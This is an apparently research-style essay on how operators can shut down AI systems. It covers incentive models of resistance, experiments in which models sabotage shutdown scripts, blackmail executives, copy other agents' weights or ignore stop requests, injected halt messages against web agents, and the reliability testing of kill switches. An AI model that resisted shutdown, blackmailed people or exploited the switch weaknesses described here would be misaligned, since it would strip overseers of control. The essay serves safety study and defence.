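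Operators can keep much of the benefit of starting gently by first removing an agent's means of resisting, such as spare credentials and outside connections, and only then slowing its work. Suppose the first step reduces p from 0.4 to 0.1 and C from 60 to 55 in the earlier model. The agent still waits. Throttling that then lowers C to 20 doesn't provoke it either, because resistance is now worth only 10. This approach depends on the operator knowing which credentials the agent holds, and on the agent not finding others between the two steps.

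Another option is to make the first step complete but reversible. The operator stops every copy at once, saves their memory and work in progress, and restarts them if the alarm turns out to be false. The copies can't respond while they are stopped. A false alarm would be more disruptive than under a throttle, but much less so than if the work were lost. Salib and Goldstein's warning about temporary measures still applies, however, if the operator restarts a misaligned system without changing it.

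### Making compliance less costly to the system

The other way to prevent resistance is to raise C, so that the system has more to lose by resisting. Conitzer's proposal to make shutdown the system's main goal is the extreme case, because the operator's switch then fulfills that goal. In a variant, the operator promises to shut the system down in return for reasonable work on some other task.

Such a system would have little reason to resist a full shutdown, but a partial one could give it a reason. Conitzer notes that a system seeking shutdown might gather power if it couldn't reach the switch, possibly to gain access to it. An operator who throttled the system and blocked its way to the switch would be keeping it from its goal, much as shutting down an ordinary system does. The system might also do great damage while shutting itself down, for instance by creating other AI systems to make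 sure it stayed off. Conitzer therefore wants the goal to specify a quick and graceful shutdown through one particular button. Even then, a system that had also learned to complete every task it was given might delay the shutdown until it had finished its other work.

Conitzer sets out the assumptions needed to prove that the scheme prevents anyone from building a dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of capabilities, there must be a weaker set that is enough to reach the button. Developers must try a system with capabilities between the two before they build the dangerous one, so progress can't come in large jumps. That system must press the button straight away, and people must then stop building stronger ones. The proof is short once these assumptions are in place, and he gives it to show how demanding they are. Competition between companies would make the last assumption hard to satisfy.

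Salib and Goldstein would instead give the system something to gain from peace. They model people and a capable, misaligned AI as players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. Their payoffs are:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

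In this prisoner's dilemma, people and the AI each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

A legal right not to be deleted could give an AI a reason to obey, but whether it works depends heavily on the payoffs. In one version of the model, an AI with this right gets 1,500 if it obeys, and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a mutual attack, which would give it only 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, however, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to satisfy the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could have by leaving it alone, so no division works for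 both sides. The AI may also doubt that people will respect the right once it becomes burdensome. If the AI is growing more powerful, people have a reason to act against it while they still can.

In the resistance model, the effect of a promise also depends on how far the system believes it. Suppose complying is worth 20 to a throttled system and resisting is worth 30, and the operator promises it a further 15 for complying. If the system fully believes the promise, complying is worth 35 and it waits. If it thinks the chance that the operator will keep its word is less than two-thirds, it resists.

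Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. These rights let people and AIs trade, and since trade benefits both sides, people have their own reasons to maintain the arrangement. The parties can also build trust through many small bargains instead of one large promise. Conflict wastes resources. If it would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect only 40%, so both would do better under any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%.

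This doesn't remove the danger of a partial shutdown. In their model with trade, peace and mutual attack are both stable, so peace depends on each side believing that the other will choose it. A sudden restriction could look like the start of an attack. An AI could also use its property to buy computing power or influence, which would help it resist. In the throttling example, rights that raised C to 35 but also raised p from 0.3 to 0.4 would not stop the system from resisting.

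Salib and Goldstein accept that granting these rights carries risks. They would make the rights conditional on the AI not using its wealth to become more dangerous, and they oppose rights to reproduce, to improve itself or to keep its activities private. Their argument concerns future systems of roughly human ability. A much more powerful AI might have nothing to gain from trade, and they regard present systems as too weak for real strategic conflict. Their proposal would therefore change the conditions in which a shutdown takes place, but it is of little use to an operator who has to stop a system immediately.

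Anthropic has taken a much smaller step. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of any it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The others were users' attachment to particular models, the value of research on old models, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own.

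Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement, and asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued a particular model. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

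An intervention can be decisive even if the operator keeps the weights, because stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. The operator does have to guard them indefinitely. In the resistance model, preserving the weights could raise the compliance value from 0, at which any chance of success makes resistance worthwhile, to the small positive value that keeps the system in the last row from resisting.

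Whether preserving a model would make it less likely to resist shutdown depends on the system's goals. A system that cares about its own survival might accept storage as better than deletion. One that cares about finishing a task gains nothing from storage, because a stored model can't work on the task. An operator might reassure that system more by promising that its replacement will finish the job. Anthropic calls preservation a small and low-cost first step, and its announcement reports no test of whether models resist less when they know about it.

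## Experiments on whether models accept shutdown

The incentive models above predict when a system would resist shutdown, and since 2025 several groups have tested what real AI systems do. In most of their experiments, the shutdown is either a request that the system can ignore or a mechanism within its reach. The results therefore show how willing a system is to resist, but reveal much less about whether it could defeat a switch outside its control.

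### Palisade's unfinished maths problems

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In the experiments it published in 2025 as *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, each model worked through a set of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

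Nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown in those runs, so the figure doesn't show disobedience. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the journal version, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. According to ScienceAlert, eight of the thirteen models interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when given no instruction about it. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced that number to six.

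Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. Telling them in the user's prompt to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that this applied even if the task was unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

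Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt, and some interfered in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. This happened even though the system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions, which OpenAI trains its models to put ahead of a user's. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate of interference from 93% to 97%. Those figures probably come from tests that used the system prompt, because the strictest wording worked well in the user prompt. This is awkward for operators, because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent shutdown rule.

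In its 2025 tests, Palisade also tried changing the instruction to refer to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". o3 then resisted less, but the other models didn't. Every model tested resisted more when told that it would never run again, though Palisade thought the models had probably recognised this as fiction. A reader who reran the experiment told the models that they would score points for allowing the shutdown, and found that adding the "never run again" warning to that prompt made no appreciable difference. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to do well at whatever they took the task to be.

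Others have reproduced at least part of the result. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small replication in which OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, despite an instruction to allow it. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a demonstration of shutdown resistance on a physical robot. In the accompanying simulated trials, an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

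### Ambiguous instructions or a wish to survive

Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, argued that the models were confused about what the user wanted. The user had asked for two incompatible things, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. They rebuilt the experiment and varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

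| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying took precedence over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after the shutdown | 100% |
| To shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

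They counted any other response as non-compliance, even a harmless attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% is not comparable with Palisade's rates of sabotage. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. After the advance warning, it still failed to comply immediately in 16% of runs, and in 89% of those runs it wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might reasonably assume that the real challenge is to get around this.

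Palisade doesn't dispute much of this. In the discussion of its original results, one of its researchers wrote that a survival drive did not seem like a good explanation for them.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the resistance ambiguity explains. According to Live Science, Palisade's researchers suggested ambiguity and survival behaviour as possible reasons, but said that these "can't be the whole explanation". The best evidence for this is that Grok 4 still resisted in two-thirds of trials after the user had said that an unfinished task was no reason to prevent the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4.

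Thorstad gives further reasons for caution about Palisade's results. The results come from a single kind of task, in which continuing did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. He considers them weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

Critics of the DeepMind reply argued that an AI that avoids shutdown to finish a task already reasons in the way people worry about, even if it does not value survival for its own sake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that ambiguous instructions could cause serious accidents. But they see a large difference between a model that takes its goal from the prompt, which a better prompt can correct, and one whose own goals persist across tasks.

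The cause of resistance matters to an operator mainly because it determines the remedy. If the cause is ambiguous instructions, clearer ones are an easy fix, but even a perfect test score afterward doesn't rule out resistance. If a model complies in all 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). An operator who shut down 10,000 such agents might meet 30 that resisted, and real emergencies will differ from the test.

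### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) describes tests in which the threat came from a person's plan and the model could try to change that person's mind. Sixteen models each played an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the assistant and that he was having an affair. In one version, the model also had an assigned goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model resorted to blackmail. The results for five of the models show how much the assigned goal mattered:

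| Model | Replacement and a conflicting goal | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |

No model blackmailed anyone when it faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. The threat of replacement alone had almost no effect on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Claude Opus 4 usually resorted to blackmail even when its replacement would have the same goals.

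Anthropic deliberately removed honest alternatives, for instance by implying that the executive's superiors were unreachable, and adjusted the scenarios until two of its own models misbehaved more often. These rates therefore don't estimate what happens in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no such case in a real deployment. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

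Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. Across 500 runs, the model used blackmail in 55.1% of those where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that tests could look too reassuring when models recognise them as tests. However, Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs might explain part of the gap. The model's stated conclusion also may not have driven its behaviour.

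Later work has made the blackmail results look less general. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding from March 2026 that such behaviour stemmed largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, and almost disappeared without that language. This doesn't easily explain why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed when it had no assigned goal, but newer models may behave differently. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

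### Models that protect other models

A model may also interfere with the shutdown of a different model. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues asked seven models to evaluate another AI agent or manage its files, tasks that would lead to that agent's shutdown if done properly. Kahn reports that all seven models protected the other agent at significant rates, although the researchers had neither asked them to do so nor stressed the importance of the task.

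Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the records showed that the model had worked well with the other agent. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other agent's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials. The rates were much lower when the model and the other agent had worked together badly. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

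Models also responded differently to their own shutdown when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it knew of another agent, and in 1% when it didn't. Testing a single agent could therefore badly underestimate shutdown resistance in a system that uses several.

Song says that her team doesn't know why the models do this. The models may be imitating stories in their training data, or they may have an overly broad idea of harm. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) notes that the study defines the behaviour purely by its outcomes and doesn't claim that the models have social feelings. The outcome is reason enough not to give one AI agent sole control over stopping another.

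### How current models respond to a stop request

*ShutdownMod* has the broadest results for 2026 models. It tested seven models by inserting six different stop requests into recordings of software work, at ten points in each recording. The 63,000 tests drew on two standard sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine.

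Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way to check the sender, and another in which they hid fake stop requests in files the models were reading. The Terminal-Bench results show how closely these problems are connected:

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
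|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of genuine shutdown requests when it could not verify them, but none once it could. Much of its apparent resistance may therefore have been sensible caution about unverified requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped no matter who asked, which gives it a good compliance score but would let an attacker halt it with a line of text.

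Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses, or a little under 1% of all tests, came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these may reflect confusion about the available responses, since in almost a fifth of non-compliant cases the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In others, it put finishing or submitting its work ahead of stopping.

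On the two sets of programming tasks, most models that failed to comply kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss these failures.

The tests have an advantage over invented scenarios, because outside AI judges found the SWE-chat conversations harder to recognise as tests than the standard programming tasks. But the researchers blocked the models' commands, and a model "stopped" by choosing to stop, so the tests never involved ending a running program. They also didn't test whether a model would try to prevent its operator from sending the shutdown request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

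### Stopping somebody else's agent

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) considers a website owner who wants to stop a stranger's harmful agent. Unlike an operator, who can choose the model and write its instructions, the owner can only put text on the page. The paper's benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data or looking for security flaws, and 250 harmless ones.

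They tested four kinds of agent: an ordinary one, one that could also see images, one whose instructions told it to ignore messages to stop, and one whose model had lost its safety training. They also tried four halt messages. One imitated a command from the agent's own system, and another was a legal notice. A third was a string of near-nonsense that a program had optimised to trigger refusals. The fourth, called AutoGuard, was the most effective of many messages that an AI had written to convince agents that their task was illegitimate. These are the rates at which the messages halted ordinary agents, with the model that lacked safety training in the last row:

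| Model | Imitation command | Legal notice | Optimised string | AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 73% | 11% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 89% | 28% | 5% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 45% | 14% | 2% | 48% |
| Gemma 4 | 20% | 3% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5, safety training removed | 36% | 0.2% | 0% | 39% |

The rates exclude runs in which the agent refused before it saw the message. They may still overstate the message's effect on GPT-5.2, which completed only 38% of the harmful tasks without a message. Grok 4.3 provides clearer evidence that a message can work, because it completed 93% of the tasks without one and 10% with the imitation command.

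Agents that could see images were, on average, even easier to halt. But when the agent's instructions told it to ignore such messages, the imitation command's success rate fell from 89% to 6% with Grok 4.3 and from 97% to 20% with GPT-5.2. AutoGuard did better with Grok 4.3, succeeding 32% of the time. Both methods are therefore a poor last resort against a deliberate attacker, who could give an agent the same instructions.

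The messages also stopped harmless agents. With no message, a harmless agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of its tasks. That fell to 22% with AutoGuard, 1.6% with the legal notice and 0.8% with the imitation command. AutoGuard halted GPT-5.2 in about half of harmful runs. If 10,000 GPT-5.2 agents visited a site and 1% were harmful, AutoGuard would stop about 50 harmful agents and make harmless ones fail about 5,600 more tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest putting messages only on sensitive pages, such as those that handle payments.

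Results in real use would probably be worse, because the researchers made sure that every agent that got far enough saw the message. They ran each combination only once, tested harmless agents on a single model, and measured whether an agent stopped rather than whether it had already done harm.

### Warnings, restrictions and full stops

None of these experiments compares throttling, a warning and a full stop on the same agents, so they cannot show which is most likely to provoke resistance, though some offer partial evidence.

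*ShutdownMod* comes closest, because its six requests gave different reasons for stopping. When models could not check a message's signature, they failed to comply with an emergency halt from a human overseer in 0.9% of SWE-bench tests and 3.1% of Terminal-Bench tests. When told that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop, they failed to comply in 20.6% and 31.1%. Kimi K3 responded to one such message, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A throttled agent might similarly hurry when resources run short. But both messages ordered a complete stop, and models failed to comply with the budget message in only 1.5% of SWE-bench runs in the main tests, where they could check the signature.

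KILLBENCH's legal notice halted agents about half as often as its imitation command, averaging 23% against 46%. Both messages told the agent to stop, but the result suggests that an operator shouldn't expect a threat of consequences to work as well as an order.

Fewer experiments have tested how models respond to restrictions. Anthropic reports that in its 2025 tests, either a plan to restrict a model's autonomy or a plan to replace it was enough to trigger misbehaviour. In one of the 2026 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project leader then restricted where the model could post. The model secretly sabotaged the experiment in response. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

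That sequence resembles a partial intervention provoking resistance, but the published rates don't compare these runs with runs that lacked the restriction. The model already objected to the experiment and might have sabotaged it anyway. It also suspected a test in 12 of the 20 runs. Ten of the other eleven models never acted covertly, although most of them sometimes intervened openly.

Timing may matter as much as severity. The models in Palisade's experiments learned of the shutdown before it happened and used that time to prevent it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time when asked to shut down after finishing their work. Waiting for a natural break is therefore a good way to shut down a well-behaved agent, but in an emergency the operator can't let the agent finish. Stopping it without notice would leave it no time to interfere.

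### Willingness and ability

A model defeats a shutdown only if it both tries to and succeeds:

P(shutdown defeated) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

Most of these experiments measure something close to the first term. Palisade put the shutdown mechanism on a computer that the model could alter, so the success rates it measured are those of an unusually weak switch. An o3 agent sabotaged 79 of 100 such shutdowns, but it would have had no obvious way to stop somebody from unplugging the server. In July 2025, Palisade judged that the models it had tested posed no significant threat, because they could not carry out long-term plans.

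That reassurance depended on limited ability, which has since grown. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were apparently pursuing test answers regained administrator access after staff had begun shutting other agents down. A low willingness to resist is also less reassuring when many copies are running. GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply in only 0.3% of the Terminal-Bench tests with a signature check. But if an operator sent a stop request to 200 copies and each had an independent 0.3% chance of ignoring it, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one would carry on. Carrying on with a programming task is far milder than attacking the switch, and an external cut-off would stop that copy too, but a request alone would leave it running.

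## How to test a shutdown mechanism

Compliance experiments measure whether a model cooperates with a shutdown. Before relying on an external cut-off, an operator also needs to know how often it fails. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries have long estimated such failure rates for their emergency equipment.

### Proof tests and partial-stroke tests

An emergency valve may stand open for years, and a fault that would keep it from closing can stay hidden until the valve is needed. Engineers express this danger as the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety mechanism does not work when called on. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, that probability rises over time because a hidden fault becomes more likely until somebody finds and repairs it. A proof test is a periodic check for such faults.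 If faults appear at a rate of λ per hour and a test every τ hours finds all of them, the average probability of failure on demand is about λτ/2.

Real tests miss some faults. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, list what the simple formula assumes. The test conditions must match a real emergency, the test must reveal every hidden fault without causing new ones, and repairs must leave the equipment as good as new. If the test finds only a share c of the faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full overhaul every T hours, the average becomes

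PFD ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

In one of their examples, hidden faults occur at a rate of one per million hours, a yearly test finds 80% of them, and the system is overhauled every ten years. The formula gives a failure probability of about 1.2%, compared with 0.44% for a perfect yearly test. Testing every day instead of every year would lower the 1.2% only to about 0.88%, because the daily test would still miss the same 20% of faults.

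HSE gives several reasons why tests miss faults. Some equipment can't survive a test, such as the canisters of powder that suppress explosions. (The electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considered has a similar problem on a much larger scale.) Other equipment can't be tested in the usual way while the plant is running, and some tests would expose workers to a different hazard. AI operators will often have trouble testing during normal operation, since a full test of a data centre's power cut-off also interrupts service to every customer in the building.

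The industrial compromise is a partial-stroke test, which moves a valve perhaps 15% or 20% of the way and then returns it, so that the plant can keep running. Rausand and Lundteigen work through an example based on industry failure data and expert judgement:

| Hidden fault | Share of all hidden faults | Chance that a partial stroke reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Valve does not start to move | 32% | 100% |
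| Valve starts but does not close fully | 8% | 0% |
| Valve starts late | 16% | 100% |
| Valve closes too slowly | 24% | 70% |
| Valve leaks when closed | 20% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a coverage of 65%. Multiplying that by 0.89, to allow for unreliable test readings, lowers it to about 58%.

An AI operator can do something similar by stopping one server in a thousand or revoking a dummy credential. This shows that the command arrives and the permissions work, but not whether the whole cluster would stop or how long that would take. Stopping a single server also can't reveal the closest equivalent of a leak, which is a shutdown that appears complete but leaves a copy running.

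### How many tests are enough

Suppose a shutdown mechanism works in 300 tests out of 300. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tests therefore support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. At the same confidence, n tests without a failure support a rate below about 3/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests, rather than about 300, to support the 1% claim.

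An operator who ran one full drill a week would need almost six years to complete 300. Ten successful drills support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 26%, which is poor evidence that a last resort will work.

Adding a second layer looks like an easier way to get a low failure rate. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But layers often share a login system, a power supply or an engineer who misunderstood the plan. Engineers use β for the share of failures that have a common cause. With p for the failure rate of each layer, the chance that both fail is roughly

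βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If β is 10% and p is 1%, both layers fail together on about 0.11% of demands, or roughly one in 1,000. That is about ten times the rate expected if the layers failed independently, and a third layer with the same common cause would barely reduce it. Reducing β to 1% would help much more, lowering the rate to about one in 5,000. An operator should therefore look for what the existing layers have in common before adding another.

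### An opponent that picks its moment

These calculations assume that emergencies occur independently of the switch's condition. That is reasonable for a pressure surge, which is no more likely when a valve is stuck, but a capable AI system might wait to act until the switch has a weakness.

Suppose nobody can operate a shutdown switch for five minutes a day, or 0.35% of the time, during a change of shift. If testers ran 300 drills at random times, there would be about a 35% chance that they all missed the gap. An emergency at a random moment would rarely fall in it either. But a system that could read the staff rota might act in those five minutes every time, so the failure rate against that system could approach 100% even if every drill had succeeded. Similarly, testers can sample many kinds of attack on the switch and report an average result, but the system needs only the attack that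 works best.

The AI system can also cause both layers to fail together. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read stored secrets, including some that belonged to a security tool. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system holds a credential controlling both layers when the operator orders a shutdown. The pair then fails at least 5% of the time, nearly 50 times the rate calculated earlier, even though each layer could pass every separate test.

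Failure statistics are still useful for accidental faults, such as a broken relay or an expired password. A switch that often fails by accident is unlikely to work better against an opponent. But an operator also needs tests in which something tries to defeat the switch. A sensible sequence starts with easy, safe checks and adds an opponent later, so that a dangerous test doesn't fail for a trivial reason.

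### Component checks and live drills

Component checks can run automatically every day. The operator might revoke a dummy credential, block a test connection, and withhold the keep-alive signal from a spare chip. Each part could then reach 300 tests in ten months. The operator can also stop every server in turn over several weeks. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* describes plants running similar campaigns to test the closure and response times of all their emergency valves.

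Testing each part separately can't show that the parts will work together. For example, an operator who can stop each of 1,000 servers individually may not be able to stop them all at once, because the program sending the commands might be running on one of those servers and get shut down before it reaches the rest.

Live drills test the complete chain of detecting, deciding, executing and verifying. Organisers simulate an incident without warning the staff, and time the response from the alert to the verified stop. Feldgoise and colleagues list "How will the intervention be evaluated and verified?" among the questions behind a shutdown order. The operator has to answer it before the drill, or nobody will know when to stop timing. The organisers could hide 20 harmless programs on the network as stand-ins for surviving copies of the AI. If staff declare the shutdown complete after finding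 18, the drill has revealed a verification failure that timing alone would have missed.

The organisers should choose the time of each drill at random from the whole week. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of those hours, so most drills will fall at night or on a weekend. The drills should also include ambiguous alerts, because the hardest decision may be whether to act at all. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers establish escalation protocols and practise them regularly.

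Some drills should begin with a partial step, such as throttling the system or stopping half its copies, and then require a full shutdown. Staff may relax once the partial step appears to work, or find that it has cut off a tool they need for the full shutdown. Comparing these drills with ones that go straight to a full shutdown would show how much time the partial step adds.

When drills are unannounced, staff may mistake a real incident for one. The operator can reduce this risk by having a few people who know the schedule watch for real alerts. But even a realistic drill can't show how the AI would respond to being shut down, because the stand-in programs don't resist. If staff stop these programs in 25 minutes, they have shown they can meet a 30-minute deadline only if we assume the AI does nothing to delay them.

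### Exercises against a stated opponent

Nuclear regulators deal with this problem through force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team attacks a power plant and the guards try to stop it. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, inspectors first work through attack scenarios on a model of the site and look for weaknesses in the defence. The team then attacks the real plant with simulated weapons and explosives. It tries to reach, and pretend to destroy, enough safety equipment that the loss would damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Meanwhile, a second group of guards protects the plant from real attackers.

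Nuclear plant operators know that an exercise is coming, but not what the attack will be. The NRC (2013) said that only the mock attackers and the inspection team knew the plan, and that attacks took place over three days and nights with different methods and targets. Plant operators used to supply the attackers, often including their own guards. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, this made the tests inconsistent, and the NRC now requires a separate team trained to NRC standards.

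These exercises have found serious weaknesses. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. He puts the current failure rate at about 5% to 10% of plants a year. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reports that the NRC counted one failure in 23 exercises in 2014. That is about 4%, but with so few exercises the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 22%. Exercises on this scale are much better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how often a defence fails.

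A shutdown exercise would use the operator's written capability profile in place of the design basis threat. The team would start with the access and resources in the profile, on a copy of the company's network. It would win if it sent a dummy file as large as the model's weights to an outside machine, or if any of its processes were still running after staff declared the shutdown complete.

Human testers work more slowly than the AI system they stand in for. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. If the system in the profile works four times as fast as people, a human team needs two hours to do what the system could do during a 30-minute shutdown. To compensate, the organisers could give the team a 90-minute head start, let it use AI agents, or give it a password that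 the system could have found.

Testers should run the same scenario with different shutdown steps. In one version, staff stop everything without warning. In others, they first send a warning, throttle the system, or remove its credentials and then throttle it. Testers need about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% and a 20% success rate for the attackers. That many runs is practical for simulations in which AI agents play the attacker, but not for exercises with a human team. A few human exercises might still show that throttling gives the attackers time to use a particular route.

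Passing a test shows only that the shutdown mechanism works against the opponent specified in the test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, says that its programme should prepare a plant for an attack "equivalent to the DBT", its design basis threat. In a shutdown exercise, the players may also fail to think of something that an AI system would try.

The result also depends on who sets the test. In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided to give plants a larger role in developing scenarios and eventually to observe exercises that the plants run themselves (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They wanted the outcomes to be used for learning and correcting weaknesses. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that such exercises give too many opportunities to favour the defenders. An AI company that runs both the attack and the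 defence would have the same conflict of interest. It could reduce the conflict by letting outsiders choose the scenario and run the attacking team, while its own staff operate the switch as they would in an emergency.

### Trials with models trained to resist

A more direct test would be to train a model to resist shutdown and then try to stop it. Lee and colleagues ran a weaker version of this test in KILLBENCH by instructing some agents to ignore messages to stop. A trial of a last-resort mechanism would also have to let the model attack the mechanism itself.

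If a model always resists shutdown, every run tests the switch. An ordinary model that resists in 0.3% of runs makes about one attempt in 300 runs, so 300 successful shutdowns are almost no evidence of whether the switch can withstand resistance. A model that always resists makes 300 attempts, so the trial estimates the chance that resistance succeeds.

Testers can also save the state of the model and its computers, and start every run from that point. They could stop the model immediately in one run, throttle it in the next and warn it in a third. Comparing the runs would show whether a partial step gives the model the time or means to defeat the later shutdown. Because this model resists anyway, testers would need to repeat the comparison with models that haven't been trained to resist to learn whether the partial step provokes resistance.

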